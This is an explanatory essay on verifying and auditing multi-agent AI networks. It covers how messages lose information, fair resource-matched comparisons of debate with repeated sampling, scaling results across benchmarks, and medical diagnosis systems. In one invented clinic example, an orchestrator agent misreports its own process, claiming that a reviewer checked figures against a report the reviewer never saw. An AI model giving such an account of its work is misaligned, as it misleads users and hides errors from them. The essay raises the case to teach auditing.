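# Verifying the outputs of interacting networks of AI models

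## What is a network of AI models, and what would it mean to verify its output?

A language model takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with its own instructions, a memory of what has happened so far and usually some tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. A *network*, which most papers call a multi-agent system, is two or more agents that exchange information while producing a joint output. Many networks have an *orchestrator*, which is an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical case from 2025. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can read at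 one time) and sends back only its findings. The lead agent uses these to write the report, and another agent adds the citations.

Someone who receives such a report may want to verify or audit it. *Verification* means establishing whether the output is correct, while an *audit* means establishing how the network produced it and which part of the network is responsible.

Networks of AI models draw on several older lines of research. Statisticians were combining separate forecasts by formula well before language models existed, and *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses a pooling rule based on Robert Bordley's work from 1982. Ensembles in machine learning similarly combine the separate predictions of several models by vote or average. Meanwhile, research on multi-agent systems studied groups of programs or robots that had to coordinate. *Exploring Large Language Model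 based Intelligent Agents* (2024) traces part of its inspiration to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which explained intelligence as the work of many simple parts. Agents in the classical systems exchanged low-level states, such as position or speed, whereas agents built on large models can exchange reasons. This contrast is central to the survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Debate between language models dates from 2023, when Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. By September of that year, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) had classified interactions between such agents as cooperative or adversarial.

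### The parts of a network and who sees what

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an agent system as a tuple $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$, a description that fits most current designs. $A$ is the set of agents. $E$ is their shared environment, meaning anything their tools can read or change, such as web pages, files or a database. $C$ is the communication topology, a list of which agents can send messages to which others. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy. The system is a single-agent system if $A$ contains one agent and a network if it contains more.

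Each agent has its own language model for reasoning, set of permitted tool calls, internal memory, and decision function, which maps the history so far to the next action. At every step the agent reads its history and chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software around the model appends both to the history. If the history outgrows the context window, the software cuts it. This software, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls scaffolding, is therefore part of the agent, and it can contain faults just as the model can.

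The orchestration policy specifies how to combine the agents' outputs (for instance, by majority vote or weighted synthesis), whether the orchestrator may override an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. These choices matter a good deal when checking the result. For example, if the orchestrator may override agents, the final answer can contradict every agent's output.

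Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by their links.

| Arrangement | Links | What a worker reads | How the joint answer arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | The task and its own tool results | The aggregator joins the outputs together |
| Centralized | Orchestrator to each worker, and back | Its assignment and its own tool results | The orchestrator collects reports, over one or more rounds, and writes the answer |
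| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | Its own tool results and the others' messages | The agents debate in rounds and form a consensus |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to workers, plus some links between workers | Its assignment, its own tool results and some messages from peers | The orchestrator writes the answer after limited exchange among the workers |

Kim and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so the aggregator in their independent arrangement only concatenates the answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. A network that votes on the separate answers has the same links but a different policy $\Omega$, so calling a system "independent" doesn't specify how it combines its answers.

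Kim and Liu (2026) describe the centralized arrangement as hub and spoke in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Workers read nothing from other spokes unless the orchestrator forwards it. The orchestrator reads every report but need not read any of the material behind them. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes a money-saving version in which small models read the raw documents and a larger model coordinates them. The most capable model in such a system may never read those documents.

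In the decentralized arrangement, every agent reads what the others send. The number of one-way links grows quickly, from six with three agents to ninety with ten. Because every agent sees the others' messages, no agent's answer is independent of the rest after the first round.

### What a message leaves out

An agent working alone keeps its whole history in one place, but agents in a network have to compress theirs into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax".

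Chu and Shen give a small example in which all the useful information is lost. A customer has ordered a part with one of two connector types. One agent has seen the order and another has seen the delivery, and each type was equally likely in both. Each agent must report the probability that the order and delivery match. Each correctly reports 50%, whatever it saw, because seeing only one of the two doesn't change the probability of a match. Whoever receives the reports learns nothing from them, though knowing both connector types would have shown whether they matched.

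They measure the loss with logarithmic loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. Let $R^*(Z)$ be the lowest expected penalty that anyone can achieve with information $Z$. The loss due to reporting is then

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U),$$

where $P^*$ stands for the agents' exact probabilities and $U$ for the evidence behind them. With the connectors, $R^*(P^*)$ is $\log 2$, the penalty for guessing at a coin toss, and $R^*(U)$ is zero. Neither agent has made an error. The whole loss comes from the format of the message.

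The same message format can be adequate for another task, so a format can't be judged without knowing the task. If three agents each read a noisy sensor on one machine, and the sensors' errors are independent given the machine's true state, the agents' probabilities are enough to recover everything the readings jointly imply. The receiver must, however, correct for any evidence that all three agents share, which would otherwise be counted more than once.

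A sender also has to select what is relevant. Suppose one agent holds a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries and another holds the error code that a machine is showing. If the manual's holder must send its message without knowing the code, the message's length must grow in proportion to the manual for the answer to be reliable. If the other agent can ask first, six bits are enough to name the entry and one bit to answer. A message that contains everything can still fail if the receiver misreads it, so Chu and Shen treat sufficiency, selection and use as separate requirements.

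Handing over unfinished work adds another difficulty. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examines handoffs in which one agent passes its work to another as a short note. A handoff can go badly because the writer understood the task but left something out, or because it never understood the task. A note can hold only what its writer has worked out. Some observations make sense only later, when combined with others, and an agent that summarizes early is likely to drop them. If each agent in a chain then writes its note from the previous one, later agents cannot recover those observations.

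Putting anything into words also discards part of the sender's internal state. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a model's choice of its next token (a word or a piece of one) carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal vector behind that choice has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. The comparison overstates the loss, since raw capacity is only an upper limit on what the vector holds. Still, the vector encodes the alternatives to the chosen word and their relative probabilities, and this information is lost when the receiver gets only the word.

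Anthropic's engineers compare passing results through a coordinator to a game of telephone. To avoid this, they have subagents save their work as files and send the coordinator a reference, so that a later agent can open the original.

### Three different things called a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) uses "panel" for a group of models from different families. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), the panel is 16 to 20 votes per question, all from one model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the "virtual panel" of doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which is a single language model playing five roles.

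Agreement among models deserves more credit in some networks than in others, because it is informative only to the extent that the members could have gone wrong separately. Copies of one model share their training, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other things that members of a panel may share, such as system prompts, retrieved context, examples, and even the same reading of an ambiguous instruction. Models from different families can share some of these too, so a mixed panel is not necessarily independent.

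Several copies of one model may or may not behave differently from a single model playing several roles, depending on what each copy reads. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls a network homogeneous if all its agents use the same base model and heterogeneous if they don't, and proves that a single model can reproduce a homogeneous network exactly under certain conditions. The conditions are that the tools give the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and that the model generates text deterministically or with shared randomness. One model that receives each role's instructions in turn and keeps one running history then produces every possible transcript with the same probability as the separate copies would. This is because at each turn both set-ups give the same model the same instructions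 and history, so the next message has the same distribution.

The proof assumes that the agents share a common history, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's subagents as they stand, since each has its own context. Copies that read the same history and differ only in their assigned roles are, for most purposes, one agent. Kim and colleagues similarly count a system as single-agent if one model instance controls one sequential loop, even when it reflects on its own output. By that definition, a model that plays five roles within one loop is probably not a network. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reserves "multi-persona" for systems that present several characters to the user, usually with the same model behind them, and "multi-agent" for systems that divide up a task.

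### Correctness, the record and responsibility

Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world. To score an output, an evaluator compares it with the *ground truth*, the answer the evaluator treats as correct. When outputs are long or have no single right form, evaluators often use a *judge*, a model that scores another model's output against a rubric or a known answer. For example, Anthropic's judge for its research system gave each report a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, based on criteria such as whether the claims matched the sources. A judge's score is still a model's opinion, whereas an *external check* is a test whose result does not depend on one, such as running code, checking a formal proof or doing an experiment.

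Whether the record is accurate depends on what happened during the run. The *trace* is the full step-by-step log of the run, including messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The trace may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some entries in a trace are better evidence than others. A database query logged by the software, along with the rows it returned, is evidence of what happened, whereas an agent's description of its own work is only evidence that the agent wrote that description.

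Responsibility for an output depends on what caused it within the network. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step at which a failed run went wrong. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) points out that an auditor must first find out which agent produced which part of the output, and that even this can be hard when the output is one continuous text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds and trigger failures that obscure where the error began.

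An invented example shows how these questions can have different answers. A user asks a centralized network which of two clinics had the lower infection rate after surgery. The source is a scanned report, which gives 18 infections in 600 operations for clinic A (3%) and 20 in 500 for clinic B (4%). A reader agent misreads clinic A's 18 infections as 48 but reports the other figures correctly. An analyst agent uses these numbers to compute rates of 8% and 4%, and concludes that clinic B did better. A reviewer agent receives the analyst's calculations, repeats the division, finds no mistake and approves. The orchestrator then writes in its summary that clinic B had the lower rate, 4% against 8%, and that a reviewer has confirmed the figures against the report.

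The answer is wrong, and anyone can confirm this in a minute by opening the report, without knowing anything about the network. The reviewer's approval isn't evidence that the answer is right, because the reviewer never received the report. Five more reviewers with the same input could have repeated the division and approved the answer too.

The trace, however, is accurate. The software logged the scan, every message and the approval. The trace contains no tool call in which the reviewer opened the report, so the summary's account of the run is false. A user who has only the summary can't discover this. The trace also lacks some information an auditor might want. If the digit was smudged, the reader's model may have given "18" almost as much probability as "48", but its message contained only one number and no sign of uncertainty.

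The reader introduced the error. If its message had said 18 instead of 48, and the other agents had worked as before, the final answer would have been right. The analyst did the arithmetic correctly on the numbers it had. The reviewer's responsibility is harder to judge, because it approved a false result but the network's designer gave it nothing to compare the figure with. The orchestrator's claim about the review did not cause the wrong answer, though it would discourage a user from looking for the mistake. An auditor who had to name one agent and one step would name the reader, but changing what the reviewer receives might do more to prevent similar failures.

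Small changes to the case show more clearly that these are separate questions. If the reader had sent "12 in 600", the analyst would have computed 2% against 4%, and the network would have correctly named clinic A on the basis of a false figure. A test that scored only the name of the clinic would have counted the run as a success. And if the printed report contained a misprint, every agent could do its job and the software could log every step accurately, but the answer would still be wrong.

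## Does a network do better than a single model with the same resources?

A network usually makes several times as many model calls as a single model, and extra calls can raise accuracy even when the agents don't communicate. If five agents working together beat one agent working once, the cause may be the collaboration or the extra calls. To measure what communication contributes, a tester has to give the single model the same resources as the network.

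### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, and that repeated attempts are independent. Each attempt uses 1,000 tokens, 500 to read the question and 500 to write the answer. A developer builds a debate network from five copies of the model. In the first round, each copy answers separately, which uses 5,000 tokens in total. In the second round, each copy rereads the question (500 tokens), reads the other four answers (2,000) and writes a new answer (500), so the five copies use 15,000 tokens in this round. The copies then vote, and in this invented example the network is right 72% of the time.

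The debate is 12 points more accurate than a single attempt, but less accurate than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. A majority vote among the five first-round answers, before any debate, would already have been right 68% of the time. With the 20,000 tokens that the network used, the developer could have asked the model the same question 20 times and taken the most common answer, which would have been right about 81% of the time. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts help them less than in this example, but comparing the network with a single attempt still overstates the benefit of debate.

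Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general formula. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads only its prompt and the others' latest answers, one debate costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts, where $r$ is the share of an attempt's tokens that goes on writing the answer. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, $k$ is 20.

According to the same paper, a network must beat a baseline that used at least as many resources to show that communication helped, but a gain can be ruled out if a baseline with no more resources did as well. A single run of the model can therefore sometimes rule out a gain, but beating it is little evidence that communication helped.

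Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six kinds of resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalize all six, and the choice of which to match can favor one side, so the experimenter should make it before seeing the results. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the network for giving each agent the same prompt, so Yang and Shi matched the tokens written. Someone paying for input tokens might still prefer the stricter test of matching total tokens, and someone in a hurry might care only that agents working in parallel finish sooner.

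Reported token counts can mislead too. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), Wu, Liang and Hu varied the number of agents building web applications from 1 to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as the number of agents grew. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, but only because the single agents had the tasks that required the most tokens. Comparing averages isn't very informative unless both systems attempt the same tasks.

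The network and the single agent also need the same model, tools and prompts, and the single agent has to be well built. Starace (2026) compared three designs for the software around a model, including a multi-agent design, on models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Changing only the design moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. If a network beats a poorly built single agent by 10 points, the single agent's poor design may explain the whole difference. Agents also give different results from run to run, so a fair test repeats each task and reports the uncertainty. On 20 tasks with one run each, a typical 95% interval extends about 20 points either side of the score.

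### Debate against repeated sampling

Early papers on debate, starting with that of Du and colleagues, reported gains over a single model. *More Agents Is All You Need*, a widely cited 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, used "agents" that were independent samples from a model, combined by majority vote. Its results are therefore evidence for repeated sampling and don't show whether communication helps.

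Choi and colleagues (2025) compared a debate among five agents with a single run and with a vote over five samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages their results over 14 pairs of model and benchmark. The single run scored 67.0%, the debate 71.5%, and the vote 74.7%. The vote used the answers that the five agents had given before debating, so it needed less compute than the debate. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than the single run, but on average the debating itself lowered the score by about 3 points compared with voting on the initial answers.

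A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $a$, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents starts out right, the round changes that share by

$$(1-p)a - pb,$$

which is positive only while $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 80% fall to 78%. Real agents are more likely to switch when more of their peers disagree with them, which this model ignores, but it does explain why debate could help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

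Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalyzed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a network had beaten a single run of the model and the study also reported a vote over several samples. The network's lead disappeared against the vote in 53 of these. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, networks scored 4.2 points lower on average. These figures aren't estimates for the whole literature, because six of the nine studies were skeptical audits.

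A new experiment in the same paper gave a closer result. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so debate used more tokens and did no better. The debaters were also unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

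Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a network produces from $C$. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than their source does:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

An ideal single agent can't do worse than the network, because it could write the messages itself and then answer as the network would have done. But real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so a network that filters the material or splits it up might recover more information than one overloaded agent does. The inequality also doesn't account for how much reasoning a model needs to extract the answer from information it already has.

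Their experiment gave a single agent and five kinds of network the same total number of thinking tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. The networks were a chain of workers, parallel workers on subtasks, specialists with different roles, a debate, and an ensemble with a judge. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning in either set-up, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, debate averaged 38.0% and the single agent 39.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

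In some individual results, the network did better. On one of the two question sets, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, debate scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. But with the Gemini models, a single call's visible thinking levelled off well below the budget Tran and Kiela had requested, while a network's several calls added up to more. A network can therefore do more thinking than a single agent even when an experiment sets equal budgets.

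Communication is easier to justify when agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents all saw evidence pointing to the wrong candidate, and each also had two of six private clues pointing to the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time. A vote among thirty samples from agents that saw only their own clues, using nearly the same number of tokens, found it 1.0% of the time. Debate therefore helped, but it still did worse than guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. All the agents mentioned their private clues in only 6% of the puzzles. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% in a single run, using 777 tokens. If a single model can read all the evidence, splitting it among several creates the extra problem of bringing it back together.

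### The 260 configurations of Kim and colleagues

Most of these experiments used questions that a model can answer in one go. Kim and colleagues tested agents that must use tools and react to what they find. They ran a single agent and the four kinds of network (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. The current version of the paper counts 260 configurations, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

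| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (about +57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (about -35%) |
| WorkBench | Office work | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (about -11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (-19.2%) |
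| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (-2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (-14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (-39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (-70.0%) |

The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise of about 28 percentage points. The average change across all benchmarks and networks was -0.3%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether a task divides naturally. In the financial task, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The network assigned the lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, and used its budget on messages about these subtasks.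 Neither subtask needed its own agent.

It is less clear than the paper suggests that the systems had equal resources. The paper reports matching them on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and on the maximum number of iterations. Yet single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralized networks took 27.7. The paper's settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and a centralized network up to 45 (three workers with three iterations each in each of five rounds). The single agent also didn't get to try several times and vote on the answer. The extra turns make the networks' losses on PlanCraft more convincing. The gain on Finance Agent is large enough that I doubt extra turns explain all of it, but the experiment doesn't show how much they explain.

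### What "17.2 times" measures

The paper's most quotable figures concern error amplification, and they are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues define two measures. The task-level measure divides the network's error rate by the single agent's:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{MAS}}}{E_{\text{SAS}}}, \qquad E = 1 - P,$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks solved, MAS stands for the multi-agent system and SAS for the single agent. They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The other measure, trace-level error amplification, is "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures", which they estimate by analyzing the tokens in the traces. The single agent is 1.0 by definition. Independent agents, whose work nobody checks, come out at 17.2. Decentralized networks reach 7.8, hybrid ones 5.1, and centralized ones, where an orchestrator can check the workers' reports, 4.4.

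The average success rates in the same paper were 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent networks and 46.3% for centralized ones. By the first formula, networks without central checking failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, not 17 times, and networks with central checking failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

The trace-level measure is also hard to interpret. The paper gives no formula for it, and it isn't obvious which coordination failures independent agents could have, since they exchange no messages. The paper's own error breakdown lists coordination failures at 0% for them. The ranking fits the sensible idea that an orchestrator catches some mistakes, but the task-level ratio is the better guide to how often an answer will be wrong.

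### What the 45% rule can predict

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's accuracy and several measures of coordination. The coefficient is 0.040 for the number of agents and -0.236 for the product of that number and single-agent accuracy. The two effects cancel at $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$ on the formula's standardized scale, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent accuracy of about 45%. Above that accuracy, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers the success rate.

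The evidence for a tendency is stronger than the evidence for that number. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from -0.074 to 0.155, so the data barely determine where the two effects cancel. The -0.236 is no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$) once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The single agent's accuracy remains a significant predictor of the system's accuracy, but this mostly means that more accurate models form more accurate networks.

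Yang and Shi prove that noise alone will make a network's gain over a single agent seem to shrink as the single agent's accuracy rises. The gain is the network's score minus the single agent's, so if the single agent has bad luck on a small set of tasks, its measured accuracy goes down and the apparent gain goes up. If real differences between models account for 80% of the variation in measured accuracy, and the true gain doesn't depend on accuracy, the slope of measured gain against measured accuracy will still be about -0.2.

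The rule correctly predicted whether the best network would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. GPT-5 nano, for example, solved one of 20 software tasks alone and seven of 20 in a centralized network. But the rule had been fitted partly to results from both benchmarks, and 20 tasks is a very small sample. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

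The full formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A much simpler formula that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little predictive accuracy.

The formula does better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based on capability alone. In a blog post about an earlier version with 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues described this as 87% of "unseen tasks", which is an overstatement because the held-out configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the formula. Someone with results on a benchmark can reasonably use the formula to choose an arrangement for another model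 on that benchmark, but not to predict how often a network will succeed at a new kind of work.

### Newer models

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, where networks did well. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% in a decentralized network, Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48% in a centralized one, and GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%. The formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. These results favor networks of capable models, though the earlier reservation about unequal turns also applies here.

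Yang and Shi's study, from October 2026, is the most direct test of the 45% rule in a new setting. They simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another model playing the customer. The network had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and a policy advisor. It could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent typically used in a conversation. Across the 13 combinations of model and company that met their basic validity checks, the network did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule predicts a gain when the single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations where it was clearly below that level, the network scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the network matched the single agent in one of these, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent usually did,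 and still scored 10 points lower in the other.

The rule correctly predicted the network's losses above 45%, but someone who believed that a single agent always wins would have predicted them too. The network's only clear gain in the study came when Yang and Shi switched to a different model to play the customer. It then won by 10 points in the combination closest to 45%, which suggests that the choice of simulated user can determine whether the network or the single agent wins.

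This network was also handicapped because its orchestrator had to give the database agent orders without seeing the tool descriptions. When ordered to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix and rerun a network with this kind of problem. They built the fix but did not rerun the main experiment. About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the network ran out of tokens. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this design but weaker evidence against networks that share tool descriptions.

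Coding agents seem to have similar trouble dividing work. Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

Networks that combine different models might do better, since one model may have knowledge that another lacks. In *ORCH* (2026), three older models analyze a question separately and another agent merges their analyses into one answer. On two of its three benchmarks, the system beat the best single model by tens of percentage points, and it also beat a simple majority vote. A gain that large is surprising on school-level arithmetic, one of the two, and the single models may have been prompted poorly. Kim and colleagues found much less benefit when they mixed models in 13 networks on BrowseComp-Plus. The centralized mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on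 average than networks made only of the stronger model, and the decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. A more informative test of a system like ORCH would compare it with the best of its three models, sampled until that model had used as many tokens as the whole network.

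## What evidence is there of gains in medicine?

Researchers have tested medical AI systems on exam questions, on simulated cases and, in a few studies, on patients or their records. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it. In a simulated case, the system may have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Only a study with patients can show whether a system works for people who forget symptoms or have nothing seriously wrong with them, and whether patients' health improves.

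### Exam questions and other benchmarks

In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam to a "council" of several copies of GPT-4. When the copies disagreed, a facilitator had them discuss the question until they reached a consensus. The council answered 97%, 93% and 94% of the questions correctly on the exam's three stages, more than single copies did.

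Shaikh and colleagues also looked at what a majority vote would have produced before any discussion. Discussion corrected 53% of the wrong majority answers. The odds of it turning a wrong majority answer into a right one were 5 times the odds of the reverse, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 22.8. Those are the figures that ten corrected answers and two spoiled ones would give, since $10/2 = 5$ and

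$$5 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/10 + 1/2}}$$

runs from 1.1 to 22.8. If those were the counts, discussion gained a net eight questions out of 325, or about 2.5 percentage points. In the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, voting on the initial answers did better than debating, so the council is a counterexample, but one that seems to rest on about a dozen questions. The discussion also took extra model calls, and a vote over more samples might have gained as much.

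*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of medical work. It compares networks with single models and with conventional methods on answering medical questions, writing summaries for lay readers, making predictions from health records and automating clinical workflows. The networks completed more of the required steps in the workflow tasks, but they did not consistently beat a strong single model on text questions. Specialized conventional methods generally did better than both networks and single models on medical images and health records, so a hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month may not need a language model.

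Final scores can also hide poor collaboration. *MedAgentAudit* (2025) examined 3,600 cases handled by six medical networks. Common failures included agents overriding a correct minority and losing important information when they combined their views.

The largest advantage for a medical network comes from a test of workload. Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave batches of small jobs, such as finding a fact in a record or calculating a dose, either to one agent or to an orchestrator that assigned each job to a separate worker. As the batches grew from 5 jobs to 80, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% and the network's from 90.6% to 65.3%. The network also used up to 65 times fewer tokens. But the jobs were unrelated, so the workers didn't need to communicate. An ordinary program that called one model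 once per job would probably have done about as well. The study is good evidence against putting 80 unrelated jobs into one context, but it doesn't show that collaboration helps.

### How Microsoft simulates a case

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has produced the best-known results in this area. Its developers tested it on the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which they built from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. In SDBench, a doctor or an AI system starts with only two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. Earlier studies usually gave a model the whole case at once.

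A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and answers the requests. Its instructions allow it to release only what a doctor could learn from each question or test. It gives no interpretation and refuses vague requests, so a request for blood work must name the specific test to get a result.

Many requests are for tests that are not in the published case. At first the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but the player could then tell which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. Microsoft's researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

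Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, for hints. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis. Finding no leaks in 508 responses is still consistent with a true leak rate of about 0.6% per response. The physicians who later took the test made about 14 requests per case, so if each request received its own response, as many as 8% of cases could have contained a leak. Leaks in 8% of cases would be far too few to explain a large lead over physicians, but they could affect a difference of a few points.

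Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5 on a rubric that physicians wrote. A 5 means the diagnosis is clinically identical or more specific. A 4 means it identifies the core disease correctly but misses a detail that would hardly change treatment. A 3 means it gives the right general category but contains a major error, or adds an unrelated diagnosis to a correct one. SDBench counts scores of 4 and above as correct.

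To check the judge, physicians graded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 by human doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint that introduced the system, reports their agreement with the judge as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The lower figure sounds worse than it is. If both graders mark 90% of diagnoses as correct, they will agree on 82% by chance, so even agreement on 53 of 56 gives a kappa of only 0.70. In all, the physicians and the judge disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

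### Five roles in one model

In MAI-DxO, the role called Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would be equally informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The five roles then debate and agree on the next action, and they commit to a diagnosis only when their certainty passes a threshold.

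The choice of tests depends on how well each one distinguishes between the remaining diagnoses. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely. A test that is positive in 90% of patients with either disease does not change the odds. A positive result on a test that is positive in 90% of patients with one disease and 10% of patients with the other raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 90%. If a model orders whatever test is customary for a symptom, money may be spent on the uninformative one.

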